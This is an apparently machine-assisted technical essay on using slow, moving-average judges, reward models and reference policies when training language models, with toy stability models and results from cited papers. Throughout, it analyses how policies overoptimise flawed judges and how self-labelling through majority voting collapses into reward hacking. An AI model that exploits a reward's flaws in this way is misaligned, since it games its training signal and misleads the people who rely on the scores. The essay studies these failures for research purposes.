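The rule mattered more when the average helped to train the model. In one experiment, a speech recogniser trained on 100 hours of labelled audio and on transcripts that its own moving average produced for another 860 hours. Without the rule, larger batches led to worse transcripts and more errors on the test set. With it, training followed the original course up to a batch eight times larger. For batches more than twice the original size, Busbridge and colleagues also had to wait to use the transcripts until the recogniser was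 as accurate as it had been when the original run began using them.

The largest difference came from BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which trains an image model without labels by having it predict the outputs of its own moving average. With the rule and a switch to the larger batch partway through training, BYOL matched the original run up to a batch size of 24,576, six times the original. At 32,768, accuracy fell by 1.6 per cent with the rule and by 44.6 per cent without it. The rule depends on adjusting the learning rate correctly, and it fails where the usual methods for adjusting it fail.

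Both of these averages influenced the training of the model they followed, though neither was a judge. A slow judge also influences the training of the reward model it follows when the policy it rewards writes the answers for the next round of comparisons.

### Correcting the lag

Because the lag is systematic, we should be able to estimate it and add it back. *EMA Without the Lag* treats the lag as a bias left over from old weights. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (2025) also splits the error of an averaged model into bias and variance, for the simpler case of linear regression.

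Block and Zhang's correction is easiest to follow with one weight θ, no noise and a fixed optimum μ. Each training step moves θ a fraction a of the way to μ. Over T steps the moves add up to

θ_T − θ_0 = aT × (μ − average of θ)

and solving for μ gives

μ = average of θ + (θ_T − θ_0)/(aT)

Say θ starts at 0, μ is 1 and a is 0.01. After 100 steps, the latest weight is 0.63 and the plain average is 0.37. The correction adds 0.63 to the average, which gives exactly 1. With noise, the corrected average is unbiased but no longer exact, and Block and Zhang prove that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller expected squared error in this idealised setting.

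A real model has a different a in every direction, and nobody can afford to measure them all. The practical method, BEMA (bias-corrected exponential moving average), uses a single multiplier α for every weight:

corrected weights = moving average + α × (latest weights − starting weights)

By default, α falls from 0.30 at step 400 to 0.19 at step 4,000. The method stores the starting weights as well as the average, so it needs two extra copies of the model instead of one.

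Block and Zhang fine-tuned language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on about 930,000 example conversations, then tested them on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and high-school exam subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned faster and scored higher with BEMA than with the plain moving average or no averaging. When the correction was too strong, scores on the reading questions collapsed. On several tests, especially with Llama3.2-1B, the unaveraged model beat both averages. Block and Zhang attribute this partly to the smaller models' trouble following instructions.

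These averages were computed from saved checkpoints, so the averaged weights never influenced training. A corrected slow judge would influence the policy throughout training, a case the experiments don't cover.

BEMA also assumes a fixed optimum, but a judge may have to follow a moving one. The double exponential moving average, which Block and Zhang tested for comparison, suits steady movement better. It doubles the moving average, then subtracts a second moving average taken over the first. The first average trails a steadily moving judge by g and the second by 2g, so the lag cancels. In Block and Zhang's language-model tests, the double average improved on the plain one but learned more slowly than BEMA.

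Removing the lag brings back some of the noise. At τ = 0.01, the double average makes independent noise about 9 times smaller, compared with 14 times for the plain average. If the newest judge suddenly stops overrating long answers by one point, the double average removes half the flaw within 32 updates, compared with 69 for the plain average. After 100 updates, however, the double average overshoots and starts to underrate long answers, by as much as 0.13 points around the 200th update. A policy training on it would learn for a while to write answers that are too short.

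## Whether the case for target networks carries over to judges

The formulas for a moving average treat the newest judge's movements as given. In training, those movements depend partly on the policy, which in turn learns from the slow judge. The usual reason to expect a slow judge to help in such a loop is its resemblance to a target network. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Deep Q-learning is unstable because the learner moves its own target.
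2. A judge that changes during training is a target of the same kind.
3. Making the target lag weakens the loop.
4. The lag leaves the right end point unchanged, so it costs only time.

The last premise is the weakest. In Q-learning, the game's rewards determine the correct values, but some judges have nothing comparable to keep their scores from drifting.

### A target that moves with the learner

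The first premise is well supported. In the example with states A and B, the values diverged simply because raising an estimate also raised its target.

Among judges, the closest equivalent is majority voting. The policy answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which counts as correct although nobody has checked it. Answers that match it earn the reward. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the case of three samples and two possible answers, + and −. If the policy answers + with probability p, a + answer wins the vote unless both other samples are −, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a − answer the probability is 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, and the average update to the policy's log-odds of answering + is proportional to

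F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The formula gives 0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4. Whichever answer starts ahead gains probability and so gets more votes, even if it is wrong, because the formula has no term for correctness.

Shared weights spread the effect between problems, much as they spread changes in value between similar screens in Atari. Ding adds a shared parameter that pushes every answer in the same direction, as a preference for a particular number would. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets signal from all of them. A small common bias grows as long as most problems are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, each takes longer to decide, so the bias has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, all of them end up with the same answer.

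In Ding's simulations, a policy that starts with a 62 to 38 split on each problem reaches that point at about 500 problems if the coupling strength is 0.1, and at about 130 if it is 0.2. This could explain why *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that training without outside labels was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse again. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, although the theory's predictions for individual runs were no better than always predicting collapse.

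Other judges fit the second premise less well. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a student model that learns to imitate a teacher. The judge is a discriminator, a model trained to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. If the discriminator trains only on the student's latest responses, the reward moves after every policy update, and the discriminator can stop detecting failures it used to catch. The proposed remedy is to mix earlier responses into the discriminator's training data, which slows the judge without averaging any weights.

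If developers refit a reward model only every few thousand policy updates, the policy already has a fixed target between refits, so a moving average adds further lag to the feedback loop between the two. If someone rewrites a prompted judge's instructions for reasons unrelated to the policy, the target moves, but there is no feedback loop for a moving average to weaken.

### Two loops with a slow judge

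Whether lag weakens a loop depends on how the judge responds to the policy. Two small linear models with invented numbers illustrate this, though real training is neither linear nor this simple.

Let x be the amount of padding in the policy's answers, compared with the ideal. The newest judge over-rewards padding by u and the slow judge by s. Padding grows at k times the slow judge's over-reward, and the slow judge follows the newest one with an averaging time T:

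dx/dt = ks

ds/dt = (u − s)/T

If one unit of time is one judge update, T is about 1/τ, so T = 100 corresponds to τ = 0.01.

In the self-reinforcing case, the newest judge learns to like padding from the policy's own padded answers, so that u = gx. Without lag, padding grows exponentially at the rate kg. With kg = 0.05, it doubles every 14 time units. With lag, it settles into exponential growth at the rate

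(√(1 + 4kgT) − 1) / 2T

At T = 100 the doubling time is 39 units, and at T = 400 it is 69. When T is large, quadrupling it only doubles the doubling time. The rate is positive for every T, so the average slows the drift but never stops it. Padding would grow even under a frozen judge that over-rewards it from the start, but linearly.

In the corrective case, people keep labelling the policy's answers and mark padding down. The newest judge's over-reward then falls at the rate cx. The policy also loses the habit at a rate d, perhaps because of a KL penalty:

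dx/dt = ks − dx

du/dt = −cx

Without lag, this loop is always stable. With d = 0.1 and kc = 0.05, the policy pads too much, then writes too little, and then pads again, but each cycle is only about a quarter the size of the last. With lag, the loop is stable only if

d(1 + dT) > kcT

For the same numbers, the left side is 0.1 + 0.01T and the right side is 0.05T, so the limit is T = 2.5. Any longer average turns the damped oscillation into a growing one. At T = 10, each cycle is about 2.6 times the size of the one before. Here the lag causes the instability, because the slow judge still rewards padding when the newest judge already penalises it, so the labels push the newest judge too far.

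This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the policy's pull back towards the ideal is fairly weak. If d² is greater than kc, the loop is stable for every T, so a policy with a strong enough pull could tolerate any amount of averaging. The second is that corrections accumulate, so the newest judge keeps moving for as long as any padding remains. If each new judge were refitted from scratch with u = −cx, the loop would be stable at any T, so the danger applies to judges that keep training from their previous weights.

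Lag can mislead a Q-network as well. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* compares using a target network to aiming at a moving target with delayed coordinates, because the update goes off course when the values change direction. *ReDiF* (2025), a paper on training faster image generators, argues informally that the systematic error of a moving-average target doesn't average away, because training keeps renewing it.

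### Two-timescale learning

One established theory does support having one learner move more slowly than the other. Vivek Borkar proved its central theorem in 1997, in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*. Two learners update at the same time, and both learning rates shrink towards zero, but the slow learner's shrinks fast enough that its ratio to the fast learner's also goes to zero. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains the effect: the slow learner is nearly stationary while the fast one updates, so the fast one has nearly settled before the slow one moves much.

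In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) set out the conditions under which a fast and a slow learner converge together with probability 1. The updates must change smoothly with the weights, which rules out networks built from the common ReLU unit. Noise must average to zero, and the weights must stay bounded. For any fixed position of the slow learner, the fast one must settle at a point that moves smoothly as the slow learner moves. The slow learner must then settle too. With equal timescales, the theory shows only that the pair keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the convergence result to data in which each sample depends on the one before, as successive game screens do.

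Heusel and colleagues applied the theorem to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator is the policy and the discriminator is the judge. The discriminator is typically the faster learner, because it has to learn new patterns before the generator can learn them from it, and a generator that changes too fast keeps presenting it with unfamiliar images. Training with separate learning rates gave better results than the conventional method on several image collections and a text benchmark. This well-known application of the theory therefore slows the policy so that the judge can keep up.

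The theorem would also cover a slow judge and a fast policy, but the policy would then have to settle on its best response to each version of the judge before the judge changed much. The best response to a flawed judge is to exploit its flaws as fully as possible, which is how overoptimisation happens. A moving average with constant τ also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions on the learning rates. In the adversarial setting, the theorem guarantees a local Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its own objective by a small change, but the answers could still be bad.

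Slowing the judge can also change which equilibrium the pair reaches. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study people who adapt to a classifier, such as loan applicants who learn what a bank looks for. In the usual analysis, the bank leads by choosing a classifier and the applicants follow. Zrnic and colleagues show that a bank can become the follower by updating faster than the applicants, and that both sides may prefer this in standard settings. Training can converge with either side in the lead. Slowing the judge may therefore give it the lead, and it isn't obvious that a judge with uncorrected errors should have it.

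### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses models that influence the data they later train on. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges more interest as a result, the higher interest makes default more likely. A judge is in the same position when it trains on comparisons of answers from a policy that was trained to score well with it.

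Their basic procedure refits the model completely to the data that the previous model brought about. A model is performatively stable if another refit would leave it unchanged. Refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model. The loss must curve upwards at least as steeply as γ in every direction, and β limits how fast its gradient changes with the weights and the data. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never converge. In one counterexample, the model has a single weight that jumps between 1 and −1 for ever.

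A moving average would nearly eliminate the swing in that example. The refit always lands on the opposite side of zero from the model in use, so the slow model ends up swinging between ±τ/(2 − τ), which is ±0.005 at τ = 0.01. More generally, suppose each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by m. Averaging changes this factor to 1 − τ(1 − m). If m is −1.5, refitting alone overshoots by more each time, but averaging with τ = 0.5 makes the factor −0.25, and the model converges quickly. If m is +1.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5τ, which is above 1 for every τ, so the model still diverges.

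The analogy with target networks works best in the overshooting case, where the judge makes a large jump and the policy responds quickly. Averaging helps there by making the jumps smaller. In the corrective model above, the newest judge already moves gradually, so averaging only delays its corrections and makes things worse.

Real judges are unlikely to meet the formal conditions. A neural network's loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere, and the policy's answers can be extremely sensitive to changes in the judge. If answers A and B start out equally likely, training the policy to the optimum with a KL penalty of strength b gives B a share of 1/(1 + e^(−gap/b)), where the gap is B's score minus A's. If the gap changes from −0.4 to 0.4, B's share rises from 40 to 60 per cent at b = 1, but from 0.03 to 99.97 per cent at b = 0.05. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation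 in Iterated RLHF*, used a penalty of 0.0001, although a real policy stops well short of the optimum. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that abrupt responses are common when decisions depend on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Sorting answers into winners and losers has the same effect.

According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, the convergence factor is multiplied by 1 − α. A loop with a factor of 1.5 would therefore converge if more than a third of the comparisons came from a fixed outside source. Adding fixed comparisons weakens the feedback without delaying corrections, so it may be a better remedy than lag where such data are available.

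The other result, which *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) credits to Farina and Perdomo (2026), involves something closer to a slow judge. It applies to no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Saving every model such an algorithm produces and using them in equal proportions yields a mixture that becomes stable however the data respond. For judges, this would mean drawing a past judge at random for each grade. This gives some support to averaging over time, but an exponential average of weights is not such a mixture, and the result guarantees only stability.

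### Whether the end point is right

Adding a target network doesn't change where Q-learning can settle. Fellows and colleagues define a solution as a set of weights for which the average update is zero when those weights supply both the estimate and the target. Once training has settled, the target network holds the same weights as the Q-network, so the equation is the same with or without it. The rewards in that equation come from the game. With a table of values and a discount below 1, those rewards determine a single solution, which is the correct one.

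If training settles, a slow judge ends up with the same weights as the newest judge, so the lag doesn't change the possible end points here either. But there may be nothing to make any of those end points right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, with majority voting, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1, and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. A slow copy of the policy starts with the same most likely answer, so using it to help with the labelling, as a method called M-GRPO does, adds no information about which answer is correct.

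He and colleagues tested several rewards of this kind, based either on agreement between answers or on the policy's confidence in them. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and only the timing of the fall differed. They attribute the timing to what the model believed before training, not to engineering choices. This is a reason to doubt that a well-chosen update rate would prevent the collapse. They did not test judges that write general grades, such as the one in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, so loops with those judges may behave differently. They also had some success with self-verification, which relies on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Performance kept improving with this method, without the same collapse.

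Outside labels help, but a stable judge can still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. The predictor has one weight θ and predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, where X is +1 or −1. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Repeated refitting settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, refitting settles at 0.25 and the best value is 0.33. Raising θ from 0.25 to 0.33 lowers the error because it makes the coin more predictable, an effect that refitting ignores.

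Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and the best models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. When the response is stronger, the stable model can be far worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the same gap exists in reinforcement learning where rewards depend on the policy. A judge could also settle into a bad stable state. If the policy writes only padded answers, people compare padded answers with one another, and the judge never learns that a short answer would have been better.

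The policy also uses its target differently from a Q-network. A Q-network regresses on its target, so if the target is off by 1, the estimate moves towards a value that is off by 1. A policy searches for whatever the judge scores highest, which favours answers the judge overrates. If 1,000 answers are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer is overrated by 3.2 on average. Averaging versions of the judge doesn't remove the errors they all share, so the policy can still find answers that those errors overrate.

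Q-learning also does some searching, because its target takes the maximum over the available actions. With 18 joystick actions, the same calculation gives 1.8. But when the program plays an overrated action, the game returns the actual reward and the action's estimated value falls. A policy that writes an overrated answer receives only the judge's inflated score, unless someone labels the answer.

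Exploitation can also do lasting damage to the policy. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers each time. A reward model with 7 billion parameters made the comparisons in place of people, and the judges had 70 million parameters. When the policy restarted from its original fine-tuned version each round, the gap between the judge's scores and the large model's narrowed. When it continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy no longer producing enough different answers to learn from after long training. A lag that keeps a flaw in the reward for longer can therefore change the policy that training produces, as well as how long training takes.

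### Time for outside checks

The best defence of slow judges is that a slower loop leaves more time for people, tests or outcome checks to detect a problem, so the judge doesn't need to find the right end point alone. In the self-reinforcing model, padding grows 4.5-fold in 30 time units without lag, but only 1.7-fold with T = 100 once its growth is steady. A developer who inspects the answers every 30 units would catch the problem much earlier in its growth with the slower judge.

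The benefit of lag depends on what outside checks correct. If they only reduce padding in the policy's answers, at a constant rate of 0.03, padding still grows with or without lag, because the slow judge eventually catches up with the newest one and rewards padding just as much. In this model, stopping that growth requires checks that reduce padding at a rate above kg = 0.05, whatever the averaging time. If the checks also reduce the slow judge's over-reward at a rate of 0.03, padding still grows at 0.02 per time unit without lag, but shrinks at 0.012 per time unit when the averaging time is T = 100.

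Lag therefore helps most when people can correct the slow judge directly. If they correct only the newest judge, the average delays their corrections, and in the corrective model even a short delay caused growing oscillations. A developer who has found and fixed a flaw would do better to copy the repaired judge over the slow one than to wait for the average to catch up.

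## A slow copy of the policy as labeller or reference

In self-rewarding training the policy is also the judge, so a slow judge is a moving average of the policy's own weights. Researchers use this slow copy as either a labeller or a reference. As a labeller, it answers the training questions, and the policy is rewarded for giving the same answers. As a reference, it is the point from which a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away, and it doesn't judge answers.

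Averaging has opposite effects on the labeller and the reference. A moving average makes the reward change more slowly when it replaces the usual labeller, which is the newest policy. The usual reference is the frozen starting policy, and replacing that with a moving average lets the policy move further than it otherwise could.

### When the reference is also the judge

The roles overlap because a KL penalty is itself a kind of reward. With a penalty of strength β, the policy π maximises the average, over its answers y, of

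R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The penalty on an answer is larger when the reference assigns it a lower probability. Moving the reference therefore changes the policy's net reward for the same answer, even if R stays fixed.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reward is just the scaled log-ratio of the policy to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method, showed that it trains the policy as a Bradley–Terry reward model whose score for an answer y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Suppose β = 1 and the policy gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent. If the reference is a starting policy that gave each answer half the time, A scores 0.18 and B scores −0.22. If the reference is a slow copy that still gives A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, because the policy recently gave A more often, A scores −0.15 and B scores 0.29. Changing the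 reference therefore reverses the judge's ranking even though the policy is the same.

TR-DPO, a method from Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024), lets the reference move. Zhang and Ba (2026) cite it in *EMA Policy Gradient* as earlier work on the same idea. A moving reference also changes how long each label keeps its influence. DPO weights each labelled pair in proportion to 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. At the start of training the gap is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once the gap reaches 3, the factor is 0.047 and the pair has little effect on training. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to 0, which makes the factor about ten times larger. A moving average raises it gradually. Both methods increase the influence of wrong labels as well as correct ones.

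### A quarter of the votes

The best-known failure of self-labelling is the collapse of majority voting. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with SRT, a method Shafayat and colleagues had published earlier that year. Bai and Wu's team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters, on the MATH competition problems without the correct answers. The reward rose and then crashed, and accuracy on held-out problems fell with it. Sampling more answers per problem delayed the crash but didn't prevent it.

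M-GRPO adds a slow copy to the vote. By default, each update covers eight problems with 32 sampled answers each, and proceeds as follows:

1. The current policy writes 24 answers to each problem, and the slow copy writes eight.
2. The program computes the entropy of each answer, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing it. It discards answers with unusually low entropy, because these tend to come from an overconfident model.
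3. The most common final answer among those left becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each remaining answer from the current policy earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. The program standardises the rewards for each problem, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. The policy then trains on the result.
5. The slow copy's weights move a share τ of the way towards the policy's.

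The entropy cutoff adapts to each problem. If a quarter of the answers have entropy below 0.4 and a quarter have entropy above 0.8, the cutoff is 0.4 − 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1.

Bai and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 held-out MATH problems (MATH500), the AIME mathematics contest, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming tasks (LiveCode). The scores are percentages:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCode |
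|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.50 | 0.83 | 29.91 | 9.61 |
| SRT, best checkpoint | 79.20 | 12.50 | 35.04 | 19.69 |
| SRT, end of run | 47.50 | 7.50 | 25.89 | 16.12 |
| M-GRPO without the filter, end of run (probably) | 79.70 | 12.50 | 37.72 | 27.12 |
| M-GRPO with the filter, end of run | 79.75 | 14.58 | 35.49 | – |

The fourth row is qualified with "probably" because the paper labels it as a second set of final SRT results. That label is almost certainly a mistake, because the row's LiveCode score beats SRT's best by 7.43 points, exactly the gain that the text reports for M-GRPO. The text also gives M-GRPO a GPQA score of 40.09 per cent, which appears in none of the tables, and a gain of 2.92 points on AIME 2024, where the table gives 2.08.

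None of this affects the main finding. SRT lost nearly 32 points on MATH500 between its best checkpoint and the end of the run, and finished worse than the untrained model. M-GRPO finished half a point above SRT's best checkpoint, but with 500 problems, chance alone can move a score of 80 per cent by about 2 points. A developer with a few hundred labelled problems could have stopped SRT at its peak and had an equally good model for mathematics, though apparently not for programming.

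M-GRPO also needed fewer samples. With the filter, it reached 77.60 per cent using eight answers per problem, two of them from the slow copy. SRT's best checkpoint came from a run with 64 answers per problem, and its best with 32 reached 74.05 per cent.

It is surprising that the slow copy could prevent a collapse with only a quarter of the votes. Suppose a problem has one popular wrong answer, and training on other problems suddenly makes the policy give it 70 per cent of the time instead of 30. The slow copy still gives it 30 per cent of the time. The wrong answer's share of all votes is then 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent, so it will usually win immediately. Even if the slow copy never gave the wrong answer, the policy could outvote it by giving that answer more than two-thirds of the time.

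The slow copy can therefore change the outcome only when the vote is fairly close. That may be enough, since a gradual collapse passes through many close votes, but Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They compared M-GRPO only with SRT, without varying the slow copy's share of the votes or trying a frozen copy in its place.

The training curves for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters show a stable reward to the end of each run. M-GRPO may have prevented the collapse or only postponed it, depending on how far the slow copy had followed the policy by then. Bai and colleagues give 0.99 as an example of a high momentum but don't report the value they used, and they show the length of the runs only in the curves.

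The meaning of a stable reward depends heavily on the missing momentum value. One pass through MATH's 7,500 training problems takes about 940 updates. At a momentum of 0.99, less than 0.01 per cent of the starting policy would remain in the slow copy after one pass, so a stable reward would be good evidence that the slow copy prevents collapse rather than only delaying it. At 0.9999, 91 per cent would remain, so the slow copy would be almost frozen and a collapse could still follow in a longer run.

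### When only the slow copy votes

Co-rewarding-II, a version of the method in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), takes its pseudo-labels from the slow copy alone. The slow copy answers each problem several times, its majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the current policy earns a reward for matching it. In the invented example above, the wrong answer would become the label only once the slow copy gave it more than half the time. If the slow copy's answers shift in step with its weights, that takes a half-life, or 69 updates at τ = 0.01, and the labels never change if the policy recovers before then.

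GRPO already keeps a reference model in memory for its KL penalty. Co-rewarding-II uses a slow copy of the policy as this reference and also as the labeller, which avoids storing another model. Updating the copy therefore changes both the answers that earn a reward and the KL penalty.

The slow copy also gets slower during training. Its update rate at step k of a run with K steps is

τ_k = τ_0 × (1 + cos(πk/K))/2

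so it falls from τ_0 to zero. Three-quarters of the way through, it is 15 per cent of its initial value. Over a run of 200 updates with τ_0 = 0.01, the starting policy's share of the slow copy falls to 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at a constant rate of 0.01. The labels can improve quickly at first, while the policy is learning most, and barely change towards the end. But the schedule stretches with the planned length of the run, so a longer run gives the slow copy more time to absorb the policy's errors.

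Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH without the correct answers and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 58.6 per cent with ordinary majority voting and 60.3 per cent with Co-rewarding-II, which uses a slow copy. Co-rewarding-II thus matched the average from training on the correct answers, although majority voting scored higher than it did on the AIME problems.

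Co-rewarding-I, which has no lag, also averaged 60.3 per cent. The current policy answers each question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each version is used as the label for the other. Zhang and colleagues report stable training with both this method and the lagged one. Combining the two gave 59.9 per cent. Both methods make it harder for the policy to get rewards by agreeing with itself, so lag may be only one way to achieve this.

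An independent comparison found a smaller gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, retrained Co-rewarding's slow-copy version alongside TTRL, in which the current policy supplies all the votes. Both methods used 32 sampled answers per problem. The average scores over eight benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Source of the labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
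|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 18.4 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| Slow copy | 18.4 | 27.1 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Current policy, averaged over many votes | 20.4 | 28.9 | 37.1 | 25.2 |
| Slow copy, averaged over many votes | 20.8 | 30.1 | 38.0 | 26.2 |

The slow copy alone added at most 0.7 points. The last two rows use Wang and colleagues' own method, which addresses a different source of noise. An answer's reward depends partly on which other answers the program happened to sample, so their method recomputes the vote for many groups of sampled answers and averages the results. This added 1.7 to 3.1 points.

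A moving average of weights can't remove this noise, which would remain even if the slow copy never changed. Suppose the slow copy solves a problem 55 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. In a vote among 16 of its answers, the wrong answer wins 26 per cent of the time and ties 18 per cent of the time. Once Wang and colleagues had averaged over many votes, switching from the current policy to the slow copy added 0.4 to 1.2 points. The steadier weights may therefore matter more when the votes are less noisy.

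The slow copy didn't make the results more repeatable either. Over five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random sampling of answers, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.76 points with the slow copy and 0.69 with the current policy. Averaging over many votes reduced these figures to 0.55 and 0.48.

But this comparison could easily have missed the slow copy's main benefit. The 8-billion-parameter runs lasted only 211 updates, and Wang and colleagues scored each method using the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. A method that peaked at update 100 and then collapsed would have kept its peak score. The performance of several methods did rise and then fall sharply during training, including both that reward the policy's own confidence. The scores are better evidence about how much a slow labeller improves the best checkpoint than about whether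 it prevents collapse.

### Learning from a slow teacher

In self-distillation, one copy of the model acts as a teacher with extra information, and the policy learns to imitate the teacher without seeing that information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses feedback on the policy's attempts as the extra information. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The same model then rereads its answer alongside the feedback and computes how likely it would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities fall mainly at the few tokens that caused the mistake.

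Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), rewards each token by

log(π(token | question, feedback) / π(token | question))

Each token's reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.5 under the policy to 0.05 under the teacher, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3. This is the log-ratio from the KL penalty with the sign reversed, so the teacher is both labeller and reference. The teacher doesn't need to generate answers, because its probabilities are the labels.

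Unlike majority voting, SDPO gets outside information from feedback such as an error message or a failed test. On a programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 per cent with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with an improved version of GRPO. But the teacher still changes whenever the policy does. Hübotter and colleagues report that training became more stable when they replaced this teacher with a moving average of the policy or mixed it with the initial teacher.

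*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) later compared a moving-average teacher with one frozen at the initial policy, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to reason at length. With the moving average, at an update rate of 0.05, the model's answers became shorter and its performance fell further than with the frozen teacher. The paper's proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which training makes the policy more confident, the moving average carries this confidence into the teacher, and the policy then learns from an even more confident teacher.

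Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers on science questions and tool use were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's and also more accurate, so short answers aren't always a bad sign. They become a problem when the model drops steps it still needs.

A simple model of the loop shows how the choice of teacher matters. Suppose the policy's confidence starts at zero, the extra information always makes the teacher more confident by b than the same weights would be without it, and the policy learns to match the teacher fully before each update of the teacher. With a frozen teacher, the policy's confidence rises to b and stops. With a moving average, the policy's confidence is b above the slow copy's before each update, so each update raises the slow copy's confidence by τb. At τ = 0.05, that adds another b every 20 updates, without limit.

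Mixing in the initial teacher does limit the policy's confidence. If the initial teacher always makes up a share ρ of the mixture, the confidence settles at b/ρ, which is 10b when ρ is 10 per cent. A moving average also starts from the initial policy, but that policy's share shrinks towards zero.

In this model a moving average only postpones the problem, but it can postpone it past the end of the run. After 200 updates, the policy's confidence is 11b at τ = 0.05 and 1.2b at τ = 0.001, so the slower teacher is nearly as good as a frozen one for a run of that length. The experiment with a rate of 0.05, a half-life of only 14 updates, is therefore weak evidence against much slower teachers.

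*I-SDPO* (2026) also uses a rate of 0.05. It describes the choice as a trade-off, because a teacher that updates faster is less independent of the policy and one that updates more slowly is more out of date, and says that no rate removes a systematic mismatch between what the teacher prefers and what earns the reward. It therefore chooses for each problem whether the policy learns from the teacher, which limits how long the mismatch can affect training.

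### A reference that follows the policy

Zhang and Ba use the slow copy only as a reference, and the reward comes from elsewhere. Their KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from its own moving average instead of from the starting policy. They compare this average to a target network, but it supplies no training targets.

Their analysis follows the lag δ, the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's. Along any one direction in the space of weights, with momentum η = 1 − τ and learning rate α, an update changes the lag to

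δ_new = (η − αβλ)δ + αg

Here g is the push from the reward, and λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change in that direction. The reference's movement multiplies the old lag by η, the penalty removes a further αβλ of it, and the reward adds αg. The formula assumes that the lag is small and that g and λ change slowly.

The lag settles down if the multiplier η − αβλ lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, so the condition is

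αβλ_max < 1 + η

where λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction. If αβλ_max is greater than η but still within the limit, the policy overshoots the reference and swings back by less each time. The limit is 2 for a frozen reference and 1.9 at η = 0.9, so averaging hardly changes it.

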